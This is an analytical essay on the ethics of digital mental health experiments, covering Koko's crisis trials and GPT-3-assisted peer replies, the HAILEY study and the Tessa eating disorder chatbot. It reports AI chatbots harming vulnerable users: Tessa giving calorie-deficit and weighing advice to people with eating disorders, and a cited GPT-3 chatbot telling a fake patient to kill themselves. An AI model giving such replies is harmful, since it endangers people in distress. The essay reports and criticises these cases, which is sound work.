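"Preexisting" is an odd description, because the paper reads as though its three authors planned the trial together, which would rule out that route. They write that "we developed" the intervention and that they decided in advance whom to include. Koko ran no other A/B tests during the study, and two private suicide prevention funds supported the research. But Morris was one of the three, so "we" may sometimes just mean Koko, and they do not specify who did what. The copy of the registration in Veeva's *Brief Online Help Seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention* has the identifier IRB17-1303, which suggests that Harvard's board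 opened its file in 2017 but does not show whether this was before or after the trial.

Jaroszewski and colleagues asked to what extent apps should tell users that they may be part of an experiment. They also asked whether experiments in health apps should have to offer more benefit relative to their risk, since the users are more likely to be vulnerable. They did not answer either question.

### The 2022 trial with Stony Brook

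Koko later worked with the laboratory of Jessica Schleider, a psychologist then at Stony Brook University, on single-session interventions, exercises that people finish in one sitting. Their Tumblr study ran from March 2021 to February 2022 and had no control group. When someone searched Tumblr for any of more than 1,300 terms, including disguised ones such as "sewer-slide" for suicide, Tumblr showed them links to crisis lines and Koko sent them a direct message. Users completed three short courses a total of 6,179 times. One course was for people who harmed themselves, and Dobias and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,194 teenagers who took it, whose average age was 15.7. After consulting Stony Brook's IRB, the researchers classed the study as not human subjects research because it was an anonymous evaluation of a programme.

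In August and September 2022, Koko ran a randomised trial, which Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) published as *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*. It included 374 people aged 18 to 25 who had used crisis-related words on Discord, Facebook Messenger, Telegram or Tumblr. The platforms directed them to Koko, which presented its privacy policy and terms and asked what they were struggling with. If their answer suggested they were at risk, Koko randomly assigned them to a group.

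The control group got a crisis hotline number. The treatment group got a one-minute exercise, with pictures of cats, that asked what had upset them, what might help them cope and whom they could talk to. It ended with a personal safety plan they could save as a screenshot and details of how to reach a hotline.

Ten minutes later, the people who had done the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness. They were also more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources Koko gave them. The second result is hard to interpret because the two groups had different resources. Someone who followed their own plan by hugging the dog could truthfully report using the resources without having contacted anyone. A ten-minute follow-up is also too short to show whether people were safer that night.

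The press discovered the trial in early 2023, when Koko was already being criticised for letting GPT-3 draft peer support messages, the subject of the next section. The coverage was harsh, and it was misleading about the participants' ages. Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) gives their ages as 18 to 25, despite its headline. Downes, in *'Horribly Unethical': Startup Experimented on Suicidal Teens on Social Media With Chatbot*, repeats another outlet's headline that also uses the word "teens". Some participants were presumably 18 or 19, but most readers would have pictured children. "Teens" is a much better description of the participants in the Tumblr study of self-harm, and probably of those in the 2017 trial too.

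Stony Brook's IRB office ruled that the university's part in the 2022 trial was not human subjects research. Schleider explained that nobody at Stony Brook had recruited participants, collected data or interacted with anyone. Koko's staff had designed the study, she said, and her laboratory only analysed de-identified data from an evaluation that Koko had already planned. (She had also co-founded a company that advises organisations on single-session interventions, which the researchers disclosed. She said it had not promoted this one.)

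If her account is right, the ruling follows OHRP's guidance closely and avoids the doubt about who designed the Harvard trial. But the data do not count as anonymous if Morris, a co-author of both crisis papers, could readily work out who the users were. Koko did not ask for names, but it had to know which account to send the follow-up to, and some accounts identify their owners. Even if the data were not anonymous, Stony Brook could argue, as Cornell could have over the Facebook study, that it was not "engaged" in the research. On either argument, the university had no duty to review the experiment.

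### What the critics objected to

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the trial "completely, horribly unethical" because it tested an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute asked what protected participants if the exercise made them feel worse, and whether Koko knew if any had later killed themselves. He also worried that demographic details in the data, including age, gender identity and sexual identity, could help someone identify participants.

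Caplan's objection is too broad, because nobody could ever improve on hotline numbers if it were always wrong to try something new on suicidal people, and a trial of a proven intervention would be pointless. What the participants would otherwise have received matters more. In 2017, the control group got everything Koko normally offered. In 2022, it got a hotline number, which many social platforms show to people who search for crisis-related words. Neither trial took away the usual help to measure a difference, so Meyer's defence of A/B testing fits these trials much better than it fits Facebook's.

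The treatment group in 2022 may have been less protected than the control group. The hotline details seem to have come at the end of the exercise, so someone who gave up halfway might not have got them from Koko. Tumblr's users had probably seen crisis lines before reaching Koko, but this is less certain for users of the other platforms. In 2017, Koko had shown the list of crisis lines first and let anyone who was ready to use it skip the rest. An outside reviewer would quite likely have asked Koko to move the hotline details to the first screen, an easy change.

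The objection about follow-up is harder to answer. Morris replied that Koko had looked at longer-term effects, and that the status quo includes no follow-up. That is a fair criticism of platforms that only show a phone number. But Koko wanted to set a new best practice for those platforms, and that requires better evidence than how people feel after ten minutes. John Draper, a former director of the national suicide lifeline, found the fall in hopelessness reassuring. He also favoured following up with people until they had reached help, if they consented.

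### Would a consent form have kept people from help?

Morris's main defence was that asking for additional consent at that moment would have driven away a great many people and blocked their access to help. He would not say whether he thought the participants had meaningfully consented.

He is right that small obstacles matter online. Kaveladze (2025) notes in *Longer Single-Session Interventions May Not Be Better* that, outside trials that pay participants, people are less likely to abandon a short exercise than a long one. In the Tumblr study, between 18% and 31% of the people who opened a course left before the second page. Pages that asked for a written answer lost another 3% to 13% of the people who saw them. A consent form with every item the Common Rule requires might well lose more.

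Neither the two trials nor the Tumblr study tested a consent step. How many people such a step would keep from using a crisis service depends heavily on when it comes. Suppose that in 2017 Koko had asked all 1,580 flagged users for permission, and that 10% had left at that point. If Koko had asked before showing the list of crisis services, 158 people would have missed the list. About 16% of the whole control group reported using a service, so perhaps 25 of those people would have gone without one. If Koko had shown the list first, the 158 people would have missed only the extra messages, which half of them would not have received anyway. The extra messages led to one additional user of a crisis service for every 23 people treated, so three or four fewer people would have used one. Even if everyone had refused, about 34 fewer people would have used one.

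So the help can come first, and the question can be short. One screen could explain that Koko is comparing two ways of supporting people, that chance decides who gets which, and that the crisis lines remain available whatever the person chooses. Koko even had the right tool to find out what this would cost. It could have shown the screen to a random half of the flagged users and compared how many in each half went on to use a crisis line. (That experiment would itself have enrolled people without asking them, but a board might well have approved it.)

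A better argument for skipping consent is that volunteers may not be typical. People who distrust professionals are probably more likely to refuse, and they are also the people crisis lines most need to reach.

A later Harvard study shows that consent is possible and that volunteers can be unusual. Coppersmith (2024), *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, reports a test of a phone version of the 2017 messages on 74 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Of these, 46 had attempted suicide at some point. Harvard's IRB approved the study, and every participant gave informed consent on a form warning that the team was not monitoring answers in real time. The tool was sent 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. In the follow-up surveys, nobody reported having used a crisis service.

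The study was small and had no control group, and most of its participants had already been in treatment and doubted that crisis lines would help. It therefore does not overturn the 2017 result, but it shows that people with serious suicidal thoughts will join a study with a proper consent form, at least if researchers pay them and ask outside an emergency.

Koko seldom gets that chance, because platforms send people to it while they are searching or posting about suicide. The US rules on emergency research, discussed later with the proposed standards, deal with a similar problem. But Koko could at least have told people afterwards. It contacted participants again in both trials, and those messages could have explained the experiment and offered to delete their data. Jaroszewski and colleagues mention no such notice. When a reporter asked Morris whether the 2022 trial had been transparent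 to its participants, he said he needed more time to think. In 2025 he told Kantor that long-term follow-up is easier when people have enrolled in a research programme, which is a good practical reason to ask them to enrol.

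## Koko's peer support messages written with GPT-3

In October 2022, a few weeks after its trial with Stony Brook, Koko let the helpers on its peer support service use GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to draft replies to people in distress. Morris announced the test on Twitter the following January, and his wording led many readers to think Koko had hidden the AI from the people receiving the replies. Those readers were probably mistaken, but Koko hadn't asked the recipients for consent, and the argument over disclosure tended to obscure this.

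### How the test worked

On the chat platform Discord, a helper normally replied to a post by choosing an opening line such as "I've been there" and adding a few sentences, according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). During the test, the helper could instead have GPT-3 draft the reply, which took seconds in Morris's demonstration video. The helper could then edit the draft, send it unchanged or reject it, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. The recipient never chatted with GPT-3 directly. Morris said that messages written this way carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

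He reported that Koko had supported about 4,000 people this way, using AI in about 30,000 messages. People rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that helpers wrote alone (p < .001), and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko withdrew the feature after a few days.

Koko published no dataset, so nobody outside can check these figures. The p-value means that chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in a thousand tries, but with this many messages even a trivial gap would pass that test. Suppose recipients had rated 30,000 AI-assisted messages and 30,000 ordinary ones, and called about 60% of them good. The standard error of the gap would be

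√(0.6 × 0.4 × 2/30,000) = 0.4 percentage points,

so a gap of 1.3 points would have been enough.

Morris also didn't mention any random assignment. If helpers chose when to use GPT-3, they may have used it more for easy posts, or the keenest helpers may have used it most. In *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023), the psychologist John Grohol pointed out that Morris did not reveal how many drafts the helpers had changed significantly, and that it was unclear whether Koko had measured harm at all.

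### What readers misunderstood

The controversy came from one line in Morris's thread: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Most readers took "people" to mean Koko's users and inferred that they hadn't known at first. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, reported that Koko had not informed the 4,000 people beforehand, and Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* gave a similar account.

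Morris replied that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he wrote that every time a helper used GPT-3, recipients saw that Koko Bot had helped. New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to reflect his clarification, but months later Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* still reported that users disliked the replies once they knew AI had written them.

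Morris's explanation fits his figures better than his tweet does. If every AI-assisted message carried the note, the people who rated those messages higher could see it. "It didn't work" would then describe the team's own impression that the replies were formulaic and sterile, which is a good reason to withdraw a feature but isn't evidence of how users felt. The only evidence that the note appeared on every message comes from Morris and Koko.

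Even if the note always appeared, it was vague. KokoBot was already the name of the chatbot that delivered everyone's messages, so a user could easily have read "in collaboration with Koko Bot" as a description of how Koko had always worked. The note didn't mention that a language model might have written the whole reply, or that this was a test. Morris said Koko explained the idea when people joined, but its welcome text on Discord promised to connect them with "real people who truly get you".

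### Who could opt in

Morris called the feature "opt-in", which was true for the helpers. The person seeking help could, in his words, "decide to read or not" a message with the note. Someone who skipped the message lost that reply, and the next one might also come from GPT-3. Koko offered no way to ask for replies written only by people.

Disclosure in a clear note would have let recipients judge the message, but it would not have given them a chance to consent, because they would have learned of the test only when the reply arrived and they were already part of it. To give consent, they needed to hear about the test beforehand and be able to refuse without losing the ordinary service.

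Such a choice would have caused little delay. If GPT-3 halved response times to well under a minute, helpers working alone must have taken well under two minutes, so a user who preferred a human reply would have waited perhaps a minute longer. Koko also had reason to expect that some people would want to be asked. According to Grohol, it released KokoBot on two Reddit forums without warning in January 2017, and users were so angry that the bot didn't last long.

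### Morris's claim that the test was exempt

Morris told Vice that if the test had been a university study, it would have fallen into an "exempt" category of research. He argued that it added no risk, involved no deception and collected no personally identifiable information, and that earlier and more complex research by Koko had been exempt. He also said he did not plan to publish the results.

Koko didn't legally need an exemption if it paid for the test privately, because the Common Rule would not have applied. Edwards's article first suggested that the test might be illegal, and later carried a correction. But the claim that a university would have found the test exempt is weak, because the exemption for harmless behavioural interventions covers only adults who agree in advance to take part. Koko's website said that most of its users were adolescents, and nobody had asked them to agree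 to anything beyond the terms of service.

The lack of identifying information doesn't help Morris's case much either, because people can be human subjects under the Common Rule even if researchers never learn their names. Not planning to publish might support a different argument, that the test was product development rather than research. But Morris then announced the result publicly with a p-value, and told Vice that he wanted to curb enthusiasm about GPT-3 replacing therapists, which is a general lesson about AI. If the earlier research he had in mind was the crisis trials, the universities had ruled only on their own part in them, as the previous section explains.

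Morris's best point is about risk. A person approved each message, Koko moderated the exchanges, and users would otherwise have received an unaided reply from an untrained stranger. GPT-3 may well have improved many replies. But the stranger was the main safeguard against a bad draft, and Morris thought he could tell that helpers had left some drafts largely unedited. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that peer support can work very well when the peers have proper training, which Koko's users did not get, and that AI made this problem worse. He thought anyone departing from standard care should be extremely cautious and disclose more than seems necessary.

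Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was passing that responsibility to the helpers who chose to use the AI. Her objection seems stronger than that of Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario, who condemned the deception of vulnerable participants. If the note did appear, Koko's fault was poor explanation rather than outright deception.

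Koko promised that its clinical advisory board would meet to discuss guidelines for future work, "specifically regarding IRB approval". Koko does not appear to have announced what the board decided. Grohol lists Matthew Nock and Jessica Schleider among the advisers, and both had written papers with Koko about its crisis trials. They are well qualified to advise on suicide research, but a discussion among a service's own collaborators cannot replace review by an independent board.

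### How an AI label changes the value of the same words

AI-written support is hard to test openly. If people value a message less because they know an AI wrote it, telling them changes what the researchers want to measure.

Koko had found in January 2018 that users rated replies lower when they thought a bot had written them. Morris, Kouddous and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 new users of the live service into two groups (*Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, 2018). Everyone received replies written by other users, but for about a third of the participants, KokoBot presented the first reply as its own idea and added that it was "just a robot" and still learning. Of the people who knew that the reply came from a peer, 60.6% rated it good, compared with 51.6% of those who thought it came from the bot.

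The apologetic wording may have caused some of the nine-point drop. Morris and colleagues suspected that the effort behind a message matters as much as its content, because people find comfort in knowing that someone took the time to think about their problem. With only the user agreement as consent, they also misled several hundred people who had come to Koko for support by telling them that a fellow user's words came from a machine.

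Later experiments by other researchers, mostly on volunteers who were not in crisis, have generally found a similar but modest penalty:

- Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had participants describe a difficult situation and then read a reply from either a person or a chatbot. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, but labelling a reply as AI reduced the effect. When both kinds of reply carried true labels, people felt equally heard, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.
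- Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, compared three labels on medical advice in a first study with 1,050 ratings of empathy. Advice labelled "AI" scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on empathy than advice labelled "human". Advice labelled "human + AI", the closest equivalent to Koko's note, scored 0.26 lower.
- Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, on advice about a relationship in trouble. In the first, participants rated the quality of the advice from 1 to 5. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label, a difference that fell short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Human advice with a human label scored only 3.64.

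Festor and colleagues' result suggests that good AI writing can more than make up for being labelled as AI, although they had selected the AI texts that sounded most human. They excluded participants who could not recall the supposed author afterwards, even though everyone had been reminded of it three times. If the three groups in the first experiment began at about the same size, roughly one in seven of the people told that AI had written the advice had forgotten or never noticed. Teenagers in distress who saw Koko's short note once would presumably miss it more often.

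Labeling support as AI-generated can even help the person receiving it. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 employed American adults. After minor upsets such as a rude remark, people worried less about being judged when support came from AI than when it came from a person, and this improved their well-being. The researchers caution that the results may not extend to serious emotional problems. Still, someone ashamed of self-harm might have more reason than most to fear a human reader's judgment.

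People do not always choose the source whose replies they rate higher. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether each reply came from a human or an AI, and labelled every reply truthfully. In the first three studies, with 543 participants, people chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher. The difference was almost one point on a seven-point scale in the first study and about 0.2 points in the third, which used high-quality human replies. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so the people who liked AI least contributed few of its ratings.

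About a quarter of the participants in the first study chose AI most of the time, and most participants switched between AI and humans at least occasionally. A service that chooses one or the other for everyone will override the wishes of many users.

### Whether this justifies hiding the source

If researchers want to know only whether GPT-3 writes better replies than people do, they have a good reason to conceal who wrote each message, because ratings of labelled messages reflect readers' feelings about AI as well as the quality of the writing. In Koko's test, the note labelling GPT-3's drafts may have made them look worse than they were, or users may have ignored it.

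A service usually needs to know whether its users will be better off when it offers AI-written messages. If it intends to be honest with them, they will know about the AI, so a test that hides it measures a benefit they may never get. Someone who feels understood and later discovers that a machine wrote the reply may end up worse off than if the reply had been mediocre. A test that labels the AI-written messages is therefore the better guide, even though the ratings will probably be lower.

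When concealment is necessary, researchers need only conceal which messages are AI-written. They can tell people beforehand that some will be, and let them refuse. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes a study, approved by a university ethics board, that did this with scientific peer reviewers. The reviewers knew that a small number of workshop submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-generated.

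Advance notice could do some harm to users of a support service, who, unlike scientific reviewers, may be in distress. Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the more people suspected AI editing, the less empathic they found replies labelled as human. A user who knows that any message might come from GPT-3 may therefore take less comfort from a real person's kindness. This would affect both groups in a randomised test, so the comparison would still be fair, but it would be a drawback for users. Koko could have limited the effect by inviting people to volunteer when they joined, giving everyone else only human replies, and telling the volunteers afterwards which messages had used AI.

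The evidence on labels therefore supports withholding some details from people who have agreed to a test, but not hiding the test itself. The effects are too small and context-dependent to justify claiming that honest research is impossible.

### HAILEY: testing the helpers first

A safer experiment on almost the same idea was already public when Koko ran its test. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 users of TalkLife, another large peer support platform, to try a writing assistant called HAILEY. Their paper, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, appeared in a journal in January 2023, the same month as Morris's thread.

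Each participant replied to ten old posts on a separate website that looked like TalkLife's chat. The researchers randomly assigned 139 of them to write with HAILEY and 161 without it, after giving everyone basic training in empathy. HAILEY used a language model adapted from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to suggest specific changes. For example, if someone wrote "Don't worry!" to a person with a stressful job, it might suggest "It must be a real struggle!" instead. Participants could accept, rework or ignore each suggestion.

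Other TalkLife users then compared pairs of replies to the same post. They found the reply written with HAILEY more empathic 46.9% of the time, the unaided reply more empathic 37.4% of the time, and the two equal in the remaining cases. Software that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the HAILEY group an average of 1.77 and the control group 1.48. The study's headline figure, a 19.6% increase, refers to this difference of 0.29 points. The gain was larger, at 38.9%, among people who said they found it hard to write supportive replies.

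The University of Washington's IRB found the study exempt, and participants saw a consent form on the first page. The researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm before the study, applied the same filter to HAILEY's suggestions and gave participants a button for reporting anything unsafe. They said language models could endanger lives in such conversations, and cited a 2020 report of a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a fake patient to kill themselves. The filter missed at least one post about self-harm because its writer had put spaces between the letters of a word. The study ran on a separate website, so the person who wrote the post could not receive a bad reply as a result of this mistake.

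The HAILEY study could not show whether the replies helped anyone, because the people who had written the old posts never received them and the raters were judging replies to somebody else's problem. The researchers acknowledged that they had measured the empathy expressed in the text, not the empathy a person seeking support would feel. They also didn't test whether an AI label would have changed the result, what would happen with users in crisis, or whether helpers would edit as carefully after months of routine use as they did in a 20-minute study.

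The best argument for Koko's live test is that it could in principle have answered some of these questions. But Koko could have started as Sharma and colleagues did, by having volunteers use GPT-3 to answer old posts and asking clinicians to look for dangerous drafts. If the results were good, it could then have recruited adult users who agreed to receive AI-assisted replies, given those replies to a random half, and followed up to check for harm. This would have taken longer than a few days, but Koko would have learned much more than it did from 30,000 messages with no published data and no clear comparison group.

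## Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot changed after its trial

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders in young women. It did modestly well in a randomised trial, and in February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put it on the charity's website. Later that year, the company that ran the software changed Tessa so that it could compose new answers. In May 2023 it gave dieting tips to people who asked about eating disorders, and NEDA took it down. Unlike Koko, which had put GPT-3 in front of users with very little testing, Tessa's developers had tested their chatbot, but NEDA's visitors ended up using a version that the trial had not covered.

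### The programme and its trial

Tessa guided users through Body Positive, a version of the online course Student Bodies that uses methods from cognitive behavioural therapy. The course had worked better with a human moderator, but according to The Hospitalist (2022), moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, which made the moderated course too expensive to offer widely. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, built a chatbot with colleagues at several other universities to do some of the moderator's work. NEDA funded the project, and the chatbot ran on software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

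*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based chatbot that led users through eight conversations in a fixed order on topics such as the thin ideal, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 who scored at least 47 out of 100 on a short questionnaire about weight and shape. The researchers excluded anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder, even one below the threshold for a diagnosis, and told them how to find treatment and NEDA's helpline. The screening tool detects about 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, so it would have let some women with eating disorders into the programme.

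In the trial, published as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 352 high-risk women to the chatbot and 348 to a waiting list, then followed both groups for six months. In the table, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and a negative d means the women with the chatbot improved more.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
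|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | d = −0.20 (p = .03) | d = −0.19 (p = .04) |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 (p = .003) | No significant difference |
| Belief in the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times higher (95% CI 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times higher (95% CI 1.26 to 3.59) |

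An effect of 0.2 is small. If you picked one woman at random from each group, the one with the chatbot would have improved more about 56% of the time. The result in the last row is more impressive, although odds ratios tend to make effects sound larger than they are. Suppose 80% of the women on the waiting list stayed free of an eating disorder for six months, which is odds of 4 to 1. Odds 2.13 times as high would be about 8.5 to 1, which means just under 90% stayed free of one.

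That would be a very good result for a cheap text-based programme. It is also slightly odd, because Tessa was meant to prevent eating disorders by reducing two risk factors, but it reduced one a little and the other not at all. The confidence interval is wide enough that the true benefit could be much smaller. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who advised NEDA on research, told The Hospitalist that testing Tessa against a waiting list made it hard to know how it would compare with other kinds of help.

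### Bad replies from prewritten lines

A chatbot that sends only prewritten replies can still send a harmful one. Tessa asked users to write about when they had felt best about their bodies, and one described being underweight and able to see their bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence and offered to help them feel that way more often. When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back. The developers had written cheerful replies to suit the answers they expected, and the software sent them regardless of what the user wrote.

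Chan and colleagues found these exchanges by reading transcripts. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments. Seven of the researchers and their students divided up the transcripts each month and discussed the problems at weekly meetings. The reading took no more than 60 hours over six months, which is little time for a safety check.

Palo Alto University's institutional review board approved the study's procedures. Chan and colleagues mention informed consent only as part of the screening survey, which 210 users completed. The other 2,199 came through social media, so the board may have waived consent for them or accepted the chatbot's introduction as sufficient notice. The introduction covered privacy and crises, and warned that no one was moderating the chat in real time and that some replies might seem off.

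The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. It also used an algorithm that classified a message as positive, negative or unsure and chose a prewritten reply to match. From 10 March 2020, after many such changes, the researchers reviewed another 26,305 lines of comments and found only a few minor errors. Some fixes were partial. For example, the new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question, so it no longer congratulated them on starving themselves but still didn't discourage it.

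Some changes also caused new faults. In January 2020, a reminder the team added for users who had not entered a user ID broke the opt-out function, and one person who typed "STOP" kept getting messages. Chan and colleagues recommended that developers keep reading transcripts even after finalising a chatbot, because any later change can introduce unexpected problems. They published this advice in January 2022, a month before Tessa went live on NEDA's website.

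### From the trial to NEDA's website

Fitzsimmons-Craft told The Hospitalist that she had never seen research put into practice so quickly. She said NEDA would offer Tessa both to people who screened positive for an eating disorder and to those at high risk. The trial had recruited only the high-risk group. But the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA offered Tessa only to at-risk visitors.

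Later in 2022, Cass upgraded its chatbots, including Tessa, with what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". This made Tessa at least partly a generative chatbot, which uses a language model to compose replies that nobody has approved beforehand. Cass does not appear to have first tested the feature on people at risk of an eating disorder.

In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks such as chips and eat fruit instead. NEDA passed them on, and the text soon disappeared from Tessa's replies. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Rauws told NPR that NEDA had reported another unsuitable answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature, and that Cass had dealt with it at once.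 He would not describe the incident, and Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said she did not know what he was referring to.

### What Tessa advised, and why it was dangerous

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May 2023 after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, its answer included "healthy eating habits". She asked for details, and it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her eating disorder, and Tessa answered yes.

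Tessa also recommended counting calories and weighing oneself regularly. Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* reports that it recommended measuring body fat with skinfold calipers as well. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar advice. Other users said it kept giving this advice after they disclosed an eating disorder, according to a summary of BBC News' *Eating disorder group pulls chatbot sharing diet advice* (2023).

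A doctor might give the same advice to a healthy person who needed to lose weight. A deficit of 500 calories a day comes to 3,500 a week, the conventional figure for a pound of fat. For someone with anorexia, who may already be dangerously underweight, a calorie deficit can do direct physical harm, and daily counting and weighing are often part of the illness. People who binge may respond to a strict diet by bingeing or purging more. NEDA itself has reported that moderate dieters are five times more likely to develop an eating disorder, and extreme dieters 18 times, according to The Guardian's *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice*. (Some of that gap probably arises because people who are already becoming ill are more likely to diet.)

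Rauws said Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and added disclaimers to its answers, such as suggesting that users consult a healthcare provider. Neither safeguard addresses the problem. Authoritative sources contain a lot of sound weight-loss advice for the general public, so everything Tessa told Maxwell could easily have passed a check for medical accuracy.

User complaints are also a poor safeguard, because many people with an eating disorder want to lose weight and would be pleased to get a plan from a charity they trust. Conason told Yahoo Life that people often visit NEDA's website when they are only beginning to think about changing, and that such replies give them permission to carry on (*An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice*, 2023). Those who complained publicly about Tessa knew enough to recognise the advice as harmful. Most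 of them were testing it, so it isn't known whether Tessa made anyone ill.

Maxwell told *Fortune* that NEDA at first called her account a lie on social media, then deleted the comment after she sent screenshots (Chris Morris, "National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot", 2023). NEDA removed Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

### How common the bad advice was

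Thompson defended Tessa's overall record. She told The Wall Street Journal, in *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), that Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that users and Tessa exchanged over the holiday weekend (0.1%). She also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaints to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. In an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, she attributed the surge in traffic partly to "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot.

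The rate per message understates the problem. If the average conversation had 20 messages, 25,000 messages would be 1,250 conversations, and 25 bad messages in different conversations would have affected 2% of them. Those 1,250 would include conversations with people who only followed the scripted programme or never asked about food, so the rate must have been higher among people who asked Tessa how to lose weight. People with eating disorders are especially likely to ask that.

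Maxwell first asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, which can't reasonably be called an attack, though some of the weekend's visitors may well have tried to provoke bad answers. A service for this group has to answer questions about weight loss safely, whatever the user's motive.

### What Cass, NEDA and the researchers each say

Rauws told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Neither side appears to have published the contract. Both could be right, since a contract can let a supplier upgrade its software without explaining each upgrade. NEDA paid nothing for the service, which probably left it in a weak position to demand notice or testing.

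Other evidence supports Thompson's claim that she did not know. After the removal, she still told reporters that Tessa was a closed system that could not find new content. When The Wall Street Journal first asked Rauws whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, he said that some of the company's chatbots had generative features but did not say whether Tessa did. He later confirmed that it did.

Ignorance is only a partial defence for NEDA, because it had at least one warning in October 2022 and, if Rauws is right, another in early 2023. Anyone at the charity could also have asked the chatbot the questions that Maxwell asked.

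The researchers say their version could not have done this. Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that her team had programmed every response in advance because it knew AI was not ready for these users. By 2023 she was no longer involved in Tessa's development. The people who had read the transcripts every month, and would have recognised a calorie target as dangerous, had therefore lost control of the chatbot before it changed.

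The origin of the October 2022 snack advice is still in dispute. Rauws said it was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Both accounts could be true. According to Chan and colleagues' paper, Tessa could also trigger modules from X2AI's wider platform, so the company might have written the text for another purpose. Ostroff thought it didn't matter whether the text was prewritten or generated, since the effect on the reader is the same. But the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an expert reading the script could have found a bad prewritten line.

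Some critics doubt that Tessa was ever purely rule-based. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, point to the algorithm that judged the tone of users' messages, and cite Tessa's cheerful reply to someone who had written that they hated their appearance. Chan and colleagues had themselves called Tessa a hybrid. But the algorithm only chose between replies that people had written, so the original Tessa still counts as rule-based in the sense that matters for safety. The reply that the critics quote was a fixed line, and the algorithm was part of the remedy for it. (Gemma Sharp, the lead author, also develops JEM, another chatbot in the same field, which the article presents as an example of a rule-based one.)

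Their other point is much stronger. Nobody can assume that results from a rule-based chatbot will hold for a generative one, or that a chatbot's results will still apply after an upgrade. Tessa's trial provided no evidence about the answers the new feature would generate.

### Replacing the helpline

In March 2023, NEDA decided to close a helpline that had run for more than 20 years and served nearly 70,000 people in 2022. According to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, the helpline's staff learned on 27 March that their union had been certified and on 31 March that they would lose their jobs. NEDA denied that the two events were connected.

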